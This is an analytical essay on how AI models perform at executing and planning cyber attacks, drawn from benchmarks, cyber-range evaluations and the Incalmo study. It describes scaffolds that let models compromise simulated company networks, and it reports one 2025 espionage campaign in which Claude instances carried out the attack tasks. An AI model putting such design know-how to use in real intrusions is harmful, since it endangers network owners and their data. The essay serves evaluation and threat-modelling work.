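# Execution and planning in AI cyber capability: what an uneven profile means for threat models

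## What execution and planning mean in a cyber attack

A cyber attack is an attempt to enter, spy on or damage a computer system against its owner's wishes. It takes several different skills, including writing software, finding flaws in other people's software, deceiving staff and maintaining a plan for weeks. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now have some of these skills. Developers connect the models to tools that let them run commands on a computer and read the results. A model set up this way, called an "agent", can attempt parts of an attack without a person operating the computer.

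A model's capability profile is the pattern of its strengths and weaknesses across different kinds of task. The profile has been uneven in hacking, where models have done well at single tasks with a clear goal and worse at planning and running a whole attack. Analysts disagree about how much of that gap remains in late 2026, and the disagreement matters mostly because it affects threat models.

A threat model is a structured account of who might cause harm, how, with what resources, and what could stop them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how the Forum's members, the large AI developers, build one. They start from a severe outcome, write down their assumptions about the attacker's skill and tools, lay out the steps of the attack, and look for the steps where most attackers fail today. Uplift, the improvement in a person's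 results from using an AI model, matters most at those bottlenecks. The attacker's resources include the kind of model they can get. Attackers can run an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters, on their own machines without the developer's safeguards.

Some developers already include planning and execution in their thresholds, the capability levels at which they promise extra precautions. According to the Frontier Model Forum's January 2026 record, Microsoft's "medium" level covers partial help to a low-skilled attacker with tasks such as identifying targets and planning, "but not execution". OpenAI's highest level includes a model that can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from a high-level goal alone. Planning can sensibly appear at both a fairly low level and the highest one because the word covers very different things.

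### The stages of an intrusion

The best-known map of an intrusion is the "kill chain", a term from military targeting. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, adapted it to computer networks at the defence company Lockheed Martin, drawing on attacks that the company's response team saw between 2004 and 2010. Their chain has seven stages:

1. Reconnaissance: choosing and researching the target.
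2. Weaponization: preparing something harmful to send.
3. Delivery: getting it to the victim.
4. Exploitation: using a flaw, in software or in a person's judgement, to make it run.
5. Installation: leaving a hidden program behind.
6. Command and control: opening a line back to the attacker.
7. Actions on objectives: doing what the attacker came to do, such as copying files.

Hutchins and colleagues deny that attackers have an inherent advantage, because the defender can stop an attack by breaking any one of its stages. They also look beyond single intrusions to campaigns, in which an attacker takes a series of linked steps towards an aim, often over days or months. Their case study covers three attempts by the same attacker in March 2009. The third used a flaw unknown to both the software's maker and the defenders, which is close to the highest level of execution. But it failed because the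 attacker had reused the hidden program and part of the delivery route from the earlier attempts, and the defenders recognised them.

Another map, MITRE's ATT&CK, catalogues what attackers have done in real incidents. *Frequently Asked Questions*, published by MITRE, an American non-profit, explains that "tactics" are the reasons for an action (such as getting hold of passwords) and "techniques" are the ways of doing it. Unlike the stages of the kill chain, the tactics have no fixed order, because an attacker's goals change during an operation. An ATT&CK "tactic" is a goal, so the term differs from tactical planning as described below.

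### Execution and the three levels of planning

Execution is carrying out a step whose goal is already set, such as exploiting a known weakness on one machine. Planning is choosing which steps to take, in what order, and revising that choice as results come in. Planning happens at three levels, which can be illustrated with an invented case.

Strategic planning in a cyber attack means choosing the target, the purpose, the timing and how the attacker gains from success. Suppose two criminals want money. Before they use a computer, they choose a furniture importer that does most of its trade in November, reasoning that a firm in its busiest month will pay to avoid trouble. They decide to steal its supplier contracts and threaten to publish them, and they work out how to collect the payment and at what point they would give up.

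The criminals read up on the staff, then send a bookkeeper a convincing message with a harmful attachment. The bookkeeper opens it, which gives the criminals control of that computer. They now have a foothold, meaning access to part of the network from which they can move further. The contracts are elsewhere on the network. The criminals see two possible routes, one through an old warehouse system that nobody seems to maintain and the other through the account of a technician who can open almost everything. They choose the warehouse system because they seem less likely to be noticed there, spend two days on it, find that it doesn't lead to the contracts, and go back for the technician's account. Operational planning is finding and keeping to a route through a network towards a given objective, and turning back is as much a part of it as the first choice. The kill chain puts nearly all of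 this route-finding in the last of its seven stages, so it has only one stage for the part of the attack where the route matters most.

Tactical planning is choosing the next command. Suppose an attacker requests a list of files from a machine and gets an error. They must then decide whether to reword the request, try another tool, or check whether the machine is switched on. Execution is carrying out that choice, such as signing in with a password they already have or copying a folder they have already found.

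On the ninth day the criminals read the importer's accounts and discover that it is nearly bankrupt and can't pay. A competitor might buy the contracts, though, so they return to strategic planning with the technical work almost done.

People in security have long divided their work into strategic, operational and tactical levels. In *Operational Levels of Cyber Intelligence*, Mattern, Felker and colleagues describe this framework as common in government and business, and warn that activities at the different levels often overlap in practice. A white paper from INSA, an American association of intelligence professionals, uses the same three levels. Both papers are about defenders' intelligence work, but the division fits attackers just as well. The overlap is greatest at the tactical level. Exploiting a weakness on one machine involves dozens of small tactical choices, so a test of execution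 nearly always includes some tactical planning. Disputes about a "planning gap" are mainly about the operational level, and to a lesser extent the strategic one.

Researchers can try to distinguish the two kinds of failure using the record of an attempt. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for penetration tests, which are authorised practice attacks. They count a failure as a capability gap when the agent names the right approach but gets the command wrong or lacks the tool. They count it as a complexity barrier when the agent has used its tools successfully earlier in the session but then forgets a password it found, commits too early to one route, or keeps exploring without acting. The first category is close to execution as defined above, and the second is close to operational planning. The match is imperfect because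 forgetting a password is arguably a fault of memory, and an agent with a good plan can still fail through small errors that pile up.

### Who does the planning in a test

Most evidence about AI and hacking comes from tests, and each kind of test leaves a different share of the planning to the model.

The simplest test is the capture-the-flag task (CTF), a self-contained hacking exercise that the player solves by finding a hidden piece of text, the "flag". The designer tells the model what to look for. Deng and colleagues add that designers build these exercises to be solvable by a single attack path, whereas a real system may have no way in. A player who knows that a path exists never has to decide whether the target is worth the effort. In some tests, the model gets even more information. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Assistant to Agent*, gave each AI system a target, the public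 identifier of a weakness in it, and a concrete goal such as reading a particular file. This setup isolates execution rather well, and the study explicitly excludes open-ended campaigns.

A cyber range is a simulated network in which an attacker must chain many steps to reach an objective. "The Last Ones", a range built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), imitates a company network and has 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model has to find the route, which requires operational planning. However, it starts with access to the network and faces no active defender, meaning a person or system that watches the network and responds during the attack. Setting off an alarm therefore has no penalty, so a range of this kind doesn't test planning to avoid detection, which is a large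 part of a human intruder's planning.

*CyScenarioBench*, from Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, sorts tests into three levels. A task-level test checks one skill. A path-level test follows one branch of an "attack tree", a diagram of the possible routes and what each step requires. This is the first level at which Irregular claims to measure planning. A campaign-level test offers several routes, with obstacles and uncertainty, and checks whether the model can adapt and recover.

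In human uplift trials, researchers give some participants a model and others only ordinary resources, such as a search engine, then compare how they do. The participant and the model can each supply planning that the other lacks.

| Setting | Who sets target and purpose | Who finds the route | Who picks the next command |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF | Task designer | Mostly the designer, who builds the path | Model |
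| Known-weakness task | Task designer | Mostly the designer, who names the weakness | Model, or a human whom it advises |
| Cyber range | Range designer, who also grants the foothold | Model, with more or less help from its scaffold | Model |
| Campaign-level scenario | Scenario designer | Model, choosing among several routes | Model |
| Human uplift trial | Experimenter | Human and model together | Usually the human, with the model's advice |
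| Real attack | Attacker | Attacker, model or both | Attacker, model or both |

None of the tests have the model choose the target and the purpose. They therefore provide almost no evidence about strategic planning, though they provide a good deal about operational planning.

The scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a working loop, complicates every row. In the loop, the model proposes an action, and the scaffold runs it and returns the output. Some scaffolds do little more than that, while others do much of the planning. Yu and colleagues list systems in which the scaffold keeps a tree of open tasks, and one, AutoPT, that moves through a set of states its designers defined in advance. In PentestGPT, the model keeps the task tree and advises while a human types the commands, which reverses the usual picture of a human planning and a machine doing the manual work. Deng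 and colleagues built a successor in which the software estimates how hard each possible route is and drops the unpromising ones. When such a system succeeds, the people who wrote the scaffold deserve part of the credit for the planning. That may matter less for a threat model than it seems to, since an attacker can use a scaffold too, provided that somebody has built a good one and shared it.

### Token budgets and time horizons

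Almost every study uses a token budget or a turn limit. The token budget is the amount of text a model may read and write during one attempt, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words), and it serves as a measure of computing effort. A turn limit caps the number of actions. A low limit of either kind can make a capable planner look like a poor one, because the attempt ends while the model is still working through a wrong approach. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 each on average, so money is not much of an obstacle for an attacker at that scale.

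A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, commonly 50% or 80%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For example, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task and a simple scaffold, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, as long as they resemble the tasks in AISI's collection. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of those tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

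The proviso about resemblance matters because AISI computes its horizons from self-contained tasks and leaves out its cyber ranges, of which it had only two. A task can take an expert eight hours because it has many parts or because it has one very hard part. A long horizon is therefore good evidence of execution and persistence, but weaker evidence that a model can find its way through a network.

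### Whether planning is a cyber skill at all

One objection is that planning is a general skill and doesn't belong in an account of cyber capability. A model that learns to plan software work may get better at planning intrusions without any training in hacking. Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, a taxonomy of hacking skills that the company last updated in April 2025, covers reconnaissance, building and using tools, staying hidden, and finding and exploiting weaknesses (including human ones). It leaves out reasoning, planning and orchestration because they are not unique to the field. In the same passage, however, Irregular says that lacking these skills commonly holds AI systems back, and that it monitors them in its own evaluations. Deng and colleagues lend the objection some support by pointing to similar limits in software engineering and web navigation.

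Irregular has since changed its practice. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, a system for scoring how difficult an attack scenario is, counts "Planning, Orchestration and Operational Diversity" as one of six capabilities. The evaluator scores the other five at each step and planning once for the whole scenario, because a plan runs through all the steps. The total is:

scenario score = P/5 + ln(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1))

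Here s₁ to sₙ are the difficulty scores of the n steps and P is the planning score, from 0 to 10. Because of the logarithm, the combined score depends mostly on the hardest step, and two steps of 3.0 combine to only about 3.7. Planning can add at most two points. In Irregular's worked example, a ten-step imitation of a Russian espionage group, planning scores 4.2 and contributes about 0.8 of the total of 5.4. The scale measures difficulty for people, so planning's modest share of the total may not reflect how hard planning is for models.

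The objection seems right about where planning skill comes from, but it is a less convincing reason to leave that skill unmeasured. A route through a network depends on facts specific to networks, such as which password opens which machine and which actions will alert defenders. If planning is largely a general skill, though, progress in it could come from work unrelated to security, and a developer who watched only hacking scores might notice that progress late.

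The question is whether models are worse at planning attacks than at executing them, whether any such gap will last, and what it means for attackers and defenders. One view is that the gap is real. Irregular describes models that do well on single tasks but fail when they must put them in sequence, and *AgentCyberRange* (2026) reports trouble with long chains of steps. A second view is that the gap is closing quickly or has already closed. It relies on ranges that, in AISI's words, require "sustained planning and execution capability". A third view is that undefended practice networks can't settle the question, so RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests with active defenders.

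## The view that models carry out steps better than they plan campaigns

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a February 2026 survey of research on general-purpose AI, states the first view briefly: models "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences", which limits what they can do without human help. ("Execute" here means running the whole attack, including planning it.) The report lists three typical failures: models run commands irrelevant to the goal, lose track of the state of the operation, and can't recover from simple errors unless a person steps in. People therefore set the strategy, divide the operation into pieces that a model can manage, and take over when something goes wrong, while the model writes code or looks for targets.

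The same chapter describes AI systems doing well at single tasks. In the final of a contest held by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one AI system found 77% of the weaknesses that the organisers had planted in real-world software. But results on single tasks were uneven. A system that finished in the top 3% of picoCTF, a contest for high-school students, solved nothing in PlaidCTF, which is for professionals. Some of the apparent gap between steps and campaigns may therefore reflect how hard the problems are.

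The paper cites four sources for the finding about long attacks: a 2023 paper on PentestGPT, a 2025 paper by Happe and Cito on language models in penetration testing, an Anthropic document about its model Claude Opus 4, and a study called *Incalmo*. Most of this evidence predates the sharp rise in hacking scores in the second half of 2025, so the finding was probably a little out of date when it appeared, though it may still be accurate for the models those studies tested.

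### Irregular's argument

Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, from late 2025, makes the fullest case for the view. On the hardest of the company's private single-skill tasks, models' success rate was near zero until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. Scores on Cybench, a public collection of CTFs, rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Irregular then asks why, given these results, nobody had seen a wave of large, fully automated break-ins.

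Irregular argues that models do worse on real networks than on puzzles because a real network has no clear boundaries. An intruder has to observe, form a guess, test it and start again, perhaps thousands of times, and Irregular says models fail to sustain this in three ways. They drift into actions that don't serve the goal. They forget the layout of the network and what they have already tried, especially as the context window (the text that a model can take into account at once) fills up. They also fail to recognise dead ends and try something else. Irregular calls increasingly long chains of steps "an effective barrier".

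Irregular sums up the pattern as strength at the "tactical layer" and weakness at the "strategic layer". Its tactical layer covers writing correct commands, reading logs and proposing the next probe of a particular service, which is execution plus some tactical planning. Its strategic layer covers working out which condition to test next and where to go when a path is blocked. This is operational planning as defined above, and does not include choosing a victim or a motive.

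The absence of automated break-ins is weak evidence by itself. Criminals may be slow to adopt new tools, developers' safeguards may stop some of them, and victims don't always know how they were attacked. Irregular's own test results are stronger evidence, but the company noted that recent models with simple scaffolds had begun to recover from straightforward dead ends, and it advised against relying on the remaining limits for defense.

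### Scoring a chain of decisions

Irregular designed CyScenarioBench to measure planning, the weaker skill, directly. Its reasoning is that a short test leaves no room for errors to build up or for a bad decision to matter much later. A model may be good at researching a network, exploiting a weakness and gaining fuller control of a machine, and still fail when it has to do all three in a row, because each step changes the situation it faces in the next. After taking over one machine, for example, it has to decide whether to dig deeper there or move on.

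Irregular builds the scenarios from real incidents. Its staff identify the decisions and constraints the attackers faced, turn these into an attack tree, and build a new private environment around it, so that a model can't succeed by remembering a published solution. Some scenarios include monitoring tools that react to the intruder, and simulated employees who vary in how easily they are deceived. The evaluators record the kind of failure as well as the result. They look for wrong choices at a branch, plans that make no progress, poor troubleshooting, and moves that rely on network details the model made up. They also measure how far the model's choices depart from the best available ones.

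The findings are less clear, because Irregular's working draft describes the method but gives no scores for any model. Irregular has a sensible reason for keeping the environments secret, but outsiders can't check how large the gap between single tasks and sequences was or which models showed it. Irregular also concedes that its instruments for tracking errors over a long run are still "coarse-grained". This is a significant limitation in a test meant to isolate planning, because a bad plan and many small mistakes can produce the same failure.

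### Incalmo with ordinary tools

The most detailed public evidence comes from *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic. The researchers built 40 simulated company networks, each with 22 to 50 machines. They used a program to generate 30 from typical office layouts and designed the other ten by hand, basing them partly on real breaches. One of the ten imitates the 2017 attack on the credit-reporting company Equifax, in which intruders entered through web servers with a publicly known weakness, found passwords stored in plain text, and used them to reach 48 databases. Depending on the network, the attacker has to copy out data or gain full control of key machines, which takes between 5 and 104 tasks.

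Each system got five 75-minute attempts at each network. The researchers counted a network as a success if the system obtained at least one of the network's targets in at least one attempt, which is a lenient standard.

The researchers first tried existing systems, in which the model writes commands one at a time for a program (or, with PentestGPT, a human) to run. The best system used Claude Sonnet 4 in a simple scaffold, with instructions that an expert had helped to write. It succeeded in 3 of the 40 networks and obtained no more than 24% of the targets in any of them. The comparison leaves out some of the strongest models of the time because OpenAI's safeguards stopped its reasoning models and GPT-5 from carrying out the attacks.

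Singer and colleagues then went through the logs by hand, comparing them with a reference solution for each network. In the networks they examined closely, 47% to 90% of the best scaffold's tasks were irrelevant, depending on the model and the network, and it carried out 6% to 41% of tasks incorrectly. PentestGPT often advised covering the intruder's tracks on the intruder's own machine. Another system, CAI, found the web servers, launched three unrelated attacks on them without first looking for a weakness, and gave up. Memory was also a problem. In one run, the model's context held 108 commands and their output, including more than 30,000 characters of file paths from a single command.

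These figures support the view less directly than they seem to. Choosing irrelevant tasks was the more common failure, and it looks like a failure of planning, but the researchers counted a task as relevant only if a successful attack required it, which is a judgement made with hindsight. An intruder who doesn't know the network has to try some things that turn out not to work. A competent human would presumably also choose many irrelevant tasks, and the study has no human comparison.

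The figure for incorrect execution is ambiguous. In one passage it is a share of the relevant tasks, which would mean the model executed most of those correctly and mainly had trouble choosing them. In a caption it is a share of all tasks, in which case the model may have executed more than half of the relevant ones incorrectly.

### What happened when software carried out the steps

The researchers built Incalmo in response. With it, the model chooses among five high-level actions: scanning a network, moving to another machine, gaining fuller control of a machine, searching it for information, and copying data out. Conventional software, with no language model in it, turns each choice into commands, so the model no longer types them. Incalmo also has services that keep an up-to-date record of the network, work out possible routes through it, and maintain reliable control of the machines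 already taken.

With Sonnet 4 choosing the actions, Incalmo succeeded in 37 of the 40 networks, and on all five attempts in 28 of them. A successful attack took between 12 and 54 minutes and cost at most $15. The researchers then tested which parts of the system mattered by removing or replacing them on smaller sets of networks.

| Version | What the model had to do | Networks where it obtained a target |
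|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary scaffold | Plan the attack and write every command | 3 of 40 |
| Full Incalmo | Choose among five high-level actions | 37 of 40 |
| Without the high-level actions | Choose among 19 small ready-made actions, with help from the services | 0 of 10, with any of ten models |
| Without the model's access to the services | Choose among the five actions and keep its own picture of the network | 1 to 5 fewer out of 10, depending on the model |
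| With models carrying out all the actions | Choose the actions and also carry them out | 0 of 3 |

The headline result of 37 needs some care because Incalmo obtained every target in only 9 of the 40 networks, and at least half the targets in 21. An earlier version of the study, which Anthropic's *cyber toolkits* described in June 2025, covered ten networks and six models. Models using Incalmo fully compromised five of those networks and partly compromised four, but achieved almost nothing without it. The current version reports the same totals for its own set of ten networks, with ten models. The basic finding has held up, but complete success is rarer across the 40 networks than the original five in ten would suggest.

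### Which skill was missing

The comparison between 3 and 37 seems to count against the view. The same model did the planning in both cases, and it succeeded once reliable software took over the low-level work, which suggests that execution had been the weak part. The choice of model also made little difference. Ten models, several of them small and already old, each succeeded in six to nine of ten networks. In the Equifax imitation, the small model Claude Haiku 3.5 with Incalmo obtained the contents of every database, whereas Sonnet 4 with ordinary tools had obtained a single file.

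In the Equifax network, Sonnet 4 first chose a web server that led nowhere, then turned back and tried the other one. It had that server searched, found the passwords and moved on to the databases. This is operational planning in the full sense, which models are said to do poorly.

The version without high-level actions complicates this reading. The models didn't have to write attack code, because they still had 19 ready-made small actions, including a working attack on one piece of web software. They could also consult the services about the network and the routes through it. None of the ten models obtained any target. Since the hard technical work was already done, they must have failed mostly at choosing and ordering many small steps, which is tactical planning. This is close to the layer where Irregular considers models strong. The two accounts put the weakness in different places, though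 they may be compatible, because a model can be good at proposing the next command without being able to plan a long sequence of them.

In the successful version, the software behind the five actions did some of the planning. When the model issues a command to move to a given machine, the software finds a route, identifies a weakness along it and selects a matching attack. For a command to copy data out, it finds the shortest path to the exit. Removing the model's access to the services doesn't remove this help, because the software can still use them. The score of 37 therefore reflects the model and the software together, and the study didn't measure how well the model would plan with reliable tools that were no more sophisticated than a human intruder's.

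The last row of the table is the most puzzling. Sonnet 3.5 failed in all three networks when it carried out every kind of action itself. When the researchers gave it only one kind to carry out, it succeeded in all three networks for some kinds, such as moving between machines. So the model could do most of the steps and could also choose among them, but it couldn't do everything in one attack. The limit of ten interactions per action may have contributed. Small failures may also have accumulated, in which case neither "bad at planning" nor "bad at execution" quite describes the problem.

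Some failures do look like purely planning failures. The three networks where Incalmo failed required the attacker to scan from outside and then again from inside, and the models didn't seem to account for the same scan giving different results from different places. Models often stopped after one target, although querying the route service would have shown them more. In one attempt, Haiku 3.5 infected the same 15 servers twice and lost 35 minutes. These lapses are real, but they are fairly modest evidence that planning is the main thing holding models back.

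The study is strong evidence that, for models from 2024 and early 2025, good results on single tasks didn't carry over to whole networks, but it is much weaker evidence that planning was the missing skill.

### Designs that separate the planner from the executor

Incalmo is one of a family of designs that assign planning and execution to different components. The separation helps because the planner reads a short report that a machine is now under control instead of the hundreds of lines of output that led there, and the executor gets a small, well-defined job. A mistake in one job is also less likely to disrupt the next, because the system keeps its record of the network outside the model's context.

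The executor can also be a model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes a 2025 campaign in which the attackers' framework had Claude break the operation into discrete tasks and hand them to other instances of Claude. The same arrangement failed in Singer and colleagues' three networks, although the attackers used a different framework and had humans involved.

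The design is limited because conventional software can perform only the actions that somebody has written for it. Singer and colleagues restricted Incalmo to publicly known weaknesses and common misconfigurations, and their networks had no defenders. Within those limits, adding about 8,000 lines of code took models from nearly always failing to nearly always getting something, and the researchers released the code. A weakness that a few researchers can engineer around is a poor basis for a threat model, whichever skill it turns out to involve.

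### Guided and unguided runs in Cybench

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, Stanford University, 2024) was an earlier attempt to separate the two skills. It divides each of 40 tasks from professional CTF competitions into a series of questions leading up to the flag. The questions for one task begin with which file contains the login details, then which file contains the weakness. In an unguided run, the model gets only the final goal. In a guided run, it answers the questions in order, so the designer has supplied most of the plan. If planning were the main obstacle, guided runs should go much better.

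With one attempt per task, guidance raised the average success rate across all eight models from 9.7% to 10.9%, a difference of half a task out of forty. GPT-4o rose from 12.5% to 17.5% and Llama 3.1 405B from 7.5% to 15%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 17.5% to 15%, and two other models also fell. Guidance helped more when the researchers allowed three attempts. With a more flexible command line, GPT-4o went from 10% to 20%, the largest gain, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 20% to 27.5%, the highest guided score. Without guidance, Claude solved no task that had taken the fastest human team longer than 11 minutes, but with guidance it solved one that had taken a human team just over two hours.

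The comparison is imperfect because unguided runs had 15 turns in total, while guided runs had five per question. But on the hardest task, the questions specified which kind of cryptographic attack to use, and none of the models could carry it out. In 2024, knowing the plan was of little use to a model that couldn't execute the steps. A planning gap of the kind Irregular describes could become visible only once models were good enough at the steps for something else to stop them.

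### Single tasks against ranges in CAIBench

The most direct test of this view would give the same models both single tasks and whole networks. Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) come close to this in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*. They work at Alias Robotics, a Spanish company, and two of the models they test are their own.

| Model | Cybench tasks solved | Cyber range challenges solved |
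|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 28% | 60% |
| alias1 (Alias Robotics) | 31% | 50% |
| alias0 (Alias Robotics) | 14% | 30% |

Every model did better on the ranges, and GPT-5 did twice as well. This appears to contradict the view, but the ranges are not much like the networks in Incalmo. The paper describes the ranges as realistic multi-host environments, but the techniques it lists for each are mostly for breaking into a single machine and then gaining fuller control of it. One of the harder ranges is largely an exercise in reverse engineering a program, so the ranges may not test operational planning. All ten also come from public collections, so the models may have seen solutions during training. The results therefore provide little evidence for or against a gap between execution and planning.

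The win rates that Sanz-Gómez and colleagues report for attack-and-defence matches, where each side protects its own services while attacking the other's, can't be compared with Cybench scores as evidence of decline. The researchers see a sharp drop in these matches, with success rates of only 20% to 40%, which they attribute to limits in reasoning under pressure. But those rates are shares of matches won, so they depend on the opponent. GPT-5 beat alias1 on four machines out of ten, drew on four and lost on two. Two evenly matched sides that drew 40% of the time would each win 30%, whatever their skill. The matches also lasted only 20 minutes. The researchers do have some grounds for disappointment, since their timelines show few captured flags and many services knocked offline.

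### Later models with standard tools

The strongest evidence against this view came from Anthropic, one of the institutions behind Incalmo. Around the start of 2026, it reported in *AI Models on Realistic Cyber Ranges* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete multistage attacks on networks with dozens of machines using only standard open-source tools, whereas earlier models had needed the custom toolkit. The gap between execution and planning had narrowed but not closed, since Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on a minority of the networks.

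According to a passage quoted in botwerks' *claude's getting better at evil* (2026), Sonnet 4.5 succeeded because it instantly recognised a publicised weakness and wrote code to exploit it, without looking anything up or trying again. Singer and colleagues had watched Sonnet 4 attempt something very similar with ordinary tools. It identified a known weakness in a web server, but the elaborate attack code it wrote was wrong. In this instance at least, the two models differed in execution, and Sonnet 4.5's better execution led to its progress through the rest of the network. This fits the reading of Incalmo in which poor execution had been hiding adequate planning.

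One example is only weak evidence for that conclusion. The vulnerability and the breach that the network seems to have imitated were both famous, so the model may have known roughly what route to take as well as the attack code. Success on an unfamiliar network would be better evidence of planning.

Irregular also no longer claims that models can't string steps together, which was the core of its argument in late 2025. In its 2026 article on scoring scenarios, the company writes that models can now chain single tasks into full operations, and mentions a group of autonomous agents that kept up an intrusion for several days and crossed several of the internal boundaries meant to contain an intruder. It still considers long chains important enough to need their own tests.

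## The view that the gap is closing

The case that models are catching up at planning rests mostly on work by one institution, AISI. It has tracked AI hacking skills since 2023, and by 2026 it was running the same models on self-contained tasks and on cyber ranges. In April 2026 it reported the first model to finish one of its ranges, a weakly defended network with a route its designers had built in. In November a later model finished a considerably harder range, with no built-in route, in all twelve attempts.

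### The narrow suite and its doubling times

AISI calls its collection of self-contained tasks the narrow suite. The full suite has 96 tasks, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (mid-2026), and covers skills such as attacking websites, breaking cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI sorts the tasks into four levels by the experience a person would need. The lowest level suits a technical person who knows little about security, such as a data analyst, and the highest, "expert", typically requires ten years' experience in the field.

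According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models were completing tasks at the second level in 2023 and began completing expert tasks in 2025. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of the expert tasks. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed them 73% of the time, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt.

That was not unique to one company's model. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that in AISI's next test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert tasks, compared with 52.4% for its predecessor, GPT-5.4. Mythos Preview scored 68.6% in the same comparison, but a difference of a few points between two models means little.

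AISI uses the narrow suite to estimate time horizons at 80% success, and it caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. At the earlier rate the horizon would grow about 2.8 times in a year, compared with nearly six times at the later rate.

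The estimated doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model is left out, and AISI derives a similar 4.2 months from the research organisation METR's tests on software tasks. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than the trend predicted. AISI couldn't say whether their results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

The suite had too few hard tasks to show how far above the trend Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were, so the results give only a lower limit on their ability. Only six tasks take a human eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even under the cap. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the cap.

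These results are strong evidence that execution has improved, but they don't by themselves support the view that the gap is closing. If models improved this quickly at single tasks but more slowly at finding their way through networks, the gap would be widening. The ranges are therefore more relevant to this question, although there are far fewer of them.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones, the 32-step range that would take a human about 20 hours, has around 20 machines divided among four sections of a company network. The model starts on the network without login details. It has to steal some, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database. AISI counts how many of the 32 steps the model completes.

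Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Two months later, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in 3 of its 10 attempts. AISI doesn't give the average for the other seven attempts, but it can be calculated. The ten attempts total 220 steps and the three complete ones account for 96, which leaves 124, or about 18 steps for each of the other seven. That is only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average, so most of the improvement came from the three attempts that got past whatever was stopping the others and finished.

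The second range, Cooling Tower, includes operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. Mythos Preview couldn't complete the range at first. It got stuck in the ordinary office computing section, so the failure was not evidence that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

Anthropic then gave AISI a newer checkpoint of the same model. In AISI's tests, it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, although The Decoder initially reported 2 of 10. A model's name and release date therefore don't fully indicate what it can do.

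The rise from 3 to 6 successes could easily be luck, because each figure comes from only ten attempts. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65% for 3 successes and 26% to 88% for 6. There is stronger evidence for the change from models that never finished to several that sometimes did, since it happened with models from two companies and on two ranges.

Both ranges had another weakness as tests of planning, besides the lack of active defenders. Their designers had arranged the machines and their flaws into a chain that leads to the objective. A model still has to find the chain, but any flaw it finds is likely to lead toward the objective, which isn't true in a real network.

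### How larger token budgets raise range scores

AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at a cyber range, 40 times the cap in its time-horizon work. Some of the progress on ranges therefore reflects the number of tokens evaluators allowed as well as the models' capabilities.

A budget limits long attacks more than short ones for a fairly mechanical reason. An agent uses tokens whenever it writes a command, reads the output or thinks about what to do next, and a longer attack has more of all three. For AISI's *More compute, more capability*, researchers took 78 CTFs and 211 software tasks, found the fewest tokens with which any model had solved each one, and compared that number with the time a skilled human would need. The relationship is roughly a power law:

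tokens needed ∝ (human time)^b, where b is between about 0.7 and 1.0

At those values, a task ten times as long needs five to ten times as many tokens, so a fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first, although there is wide variation around the trend.

The Last Ones is a clear case. No model that AISI tested could finish it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Under the 2.5-million cap, even the newer Mythos Preview would presumably have finished none of its ten attempts, and an evaluator might have concluded that it couldn't plan. The older end of AISI's chart has this problem. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 had only 10 million tokens per attempt, so they would have run out long before the end however well they planned. (They were probably poor planners too, but a missing final score isn't the evidence for it.)

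Until late 2025, a larger token budget rarely changed results. AISI explains that many models levelled off early, "struggling with state tracking, recovery from failures, and long-horizon planning". Irregular cited nearly the same faults as reasons to think that models couldn't run campaigns. From November 2025, new models could benefit from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allowed.

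This is some of the better evidence that planning itself improved, because a model that drifts from its goal or forgets what it has tried should gain little from a longer attempt. It isn't conclusive, though, since persistence can partly replace planning. On an undefended network, a model can try many bad ideas before it reaches a good one because each failure only uses up tokens, but an intruder who has to stay unnoticed can't do that.

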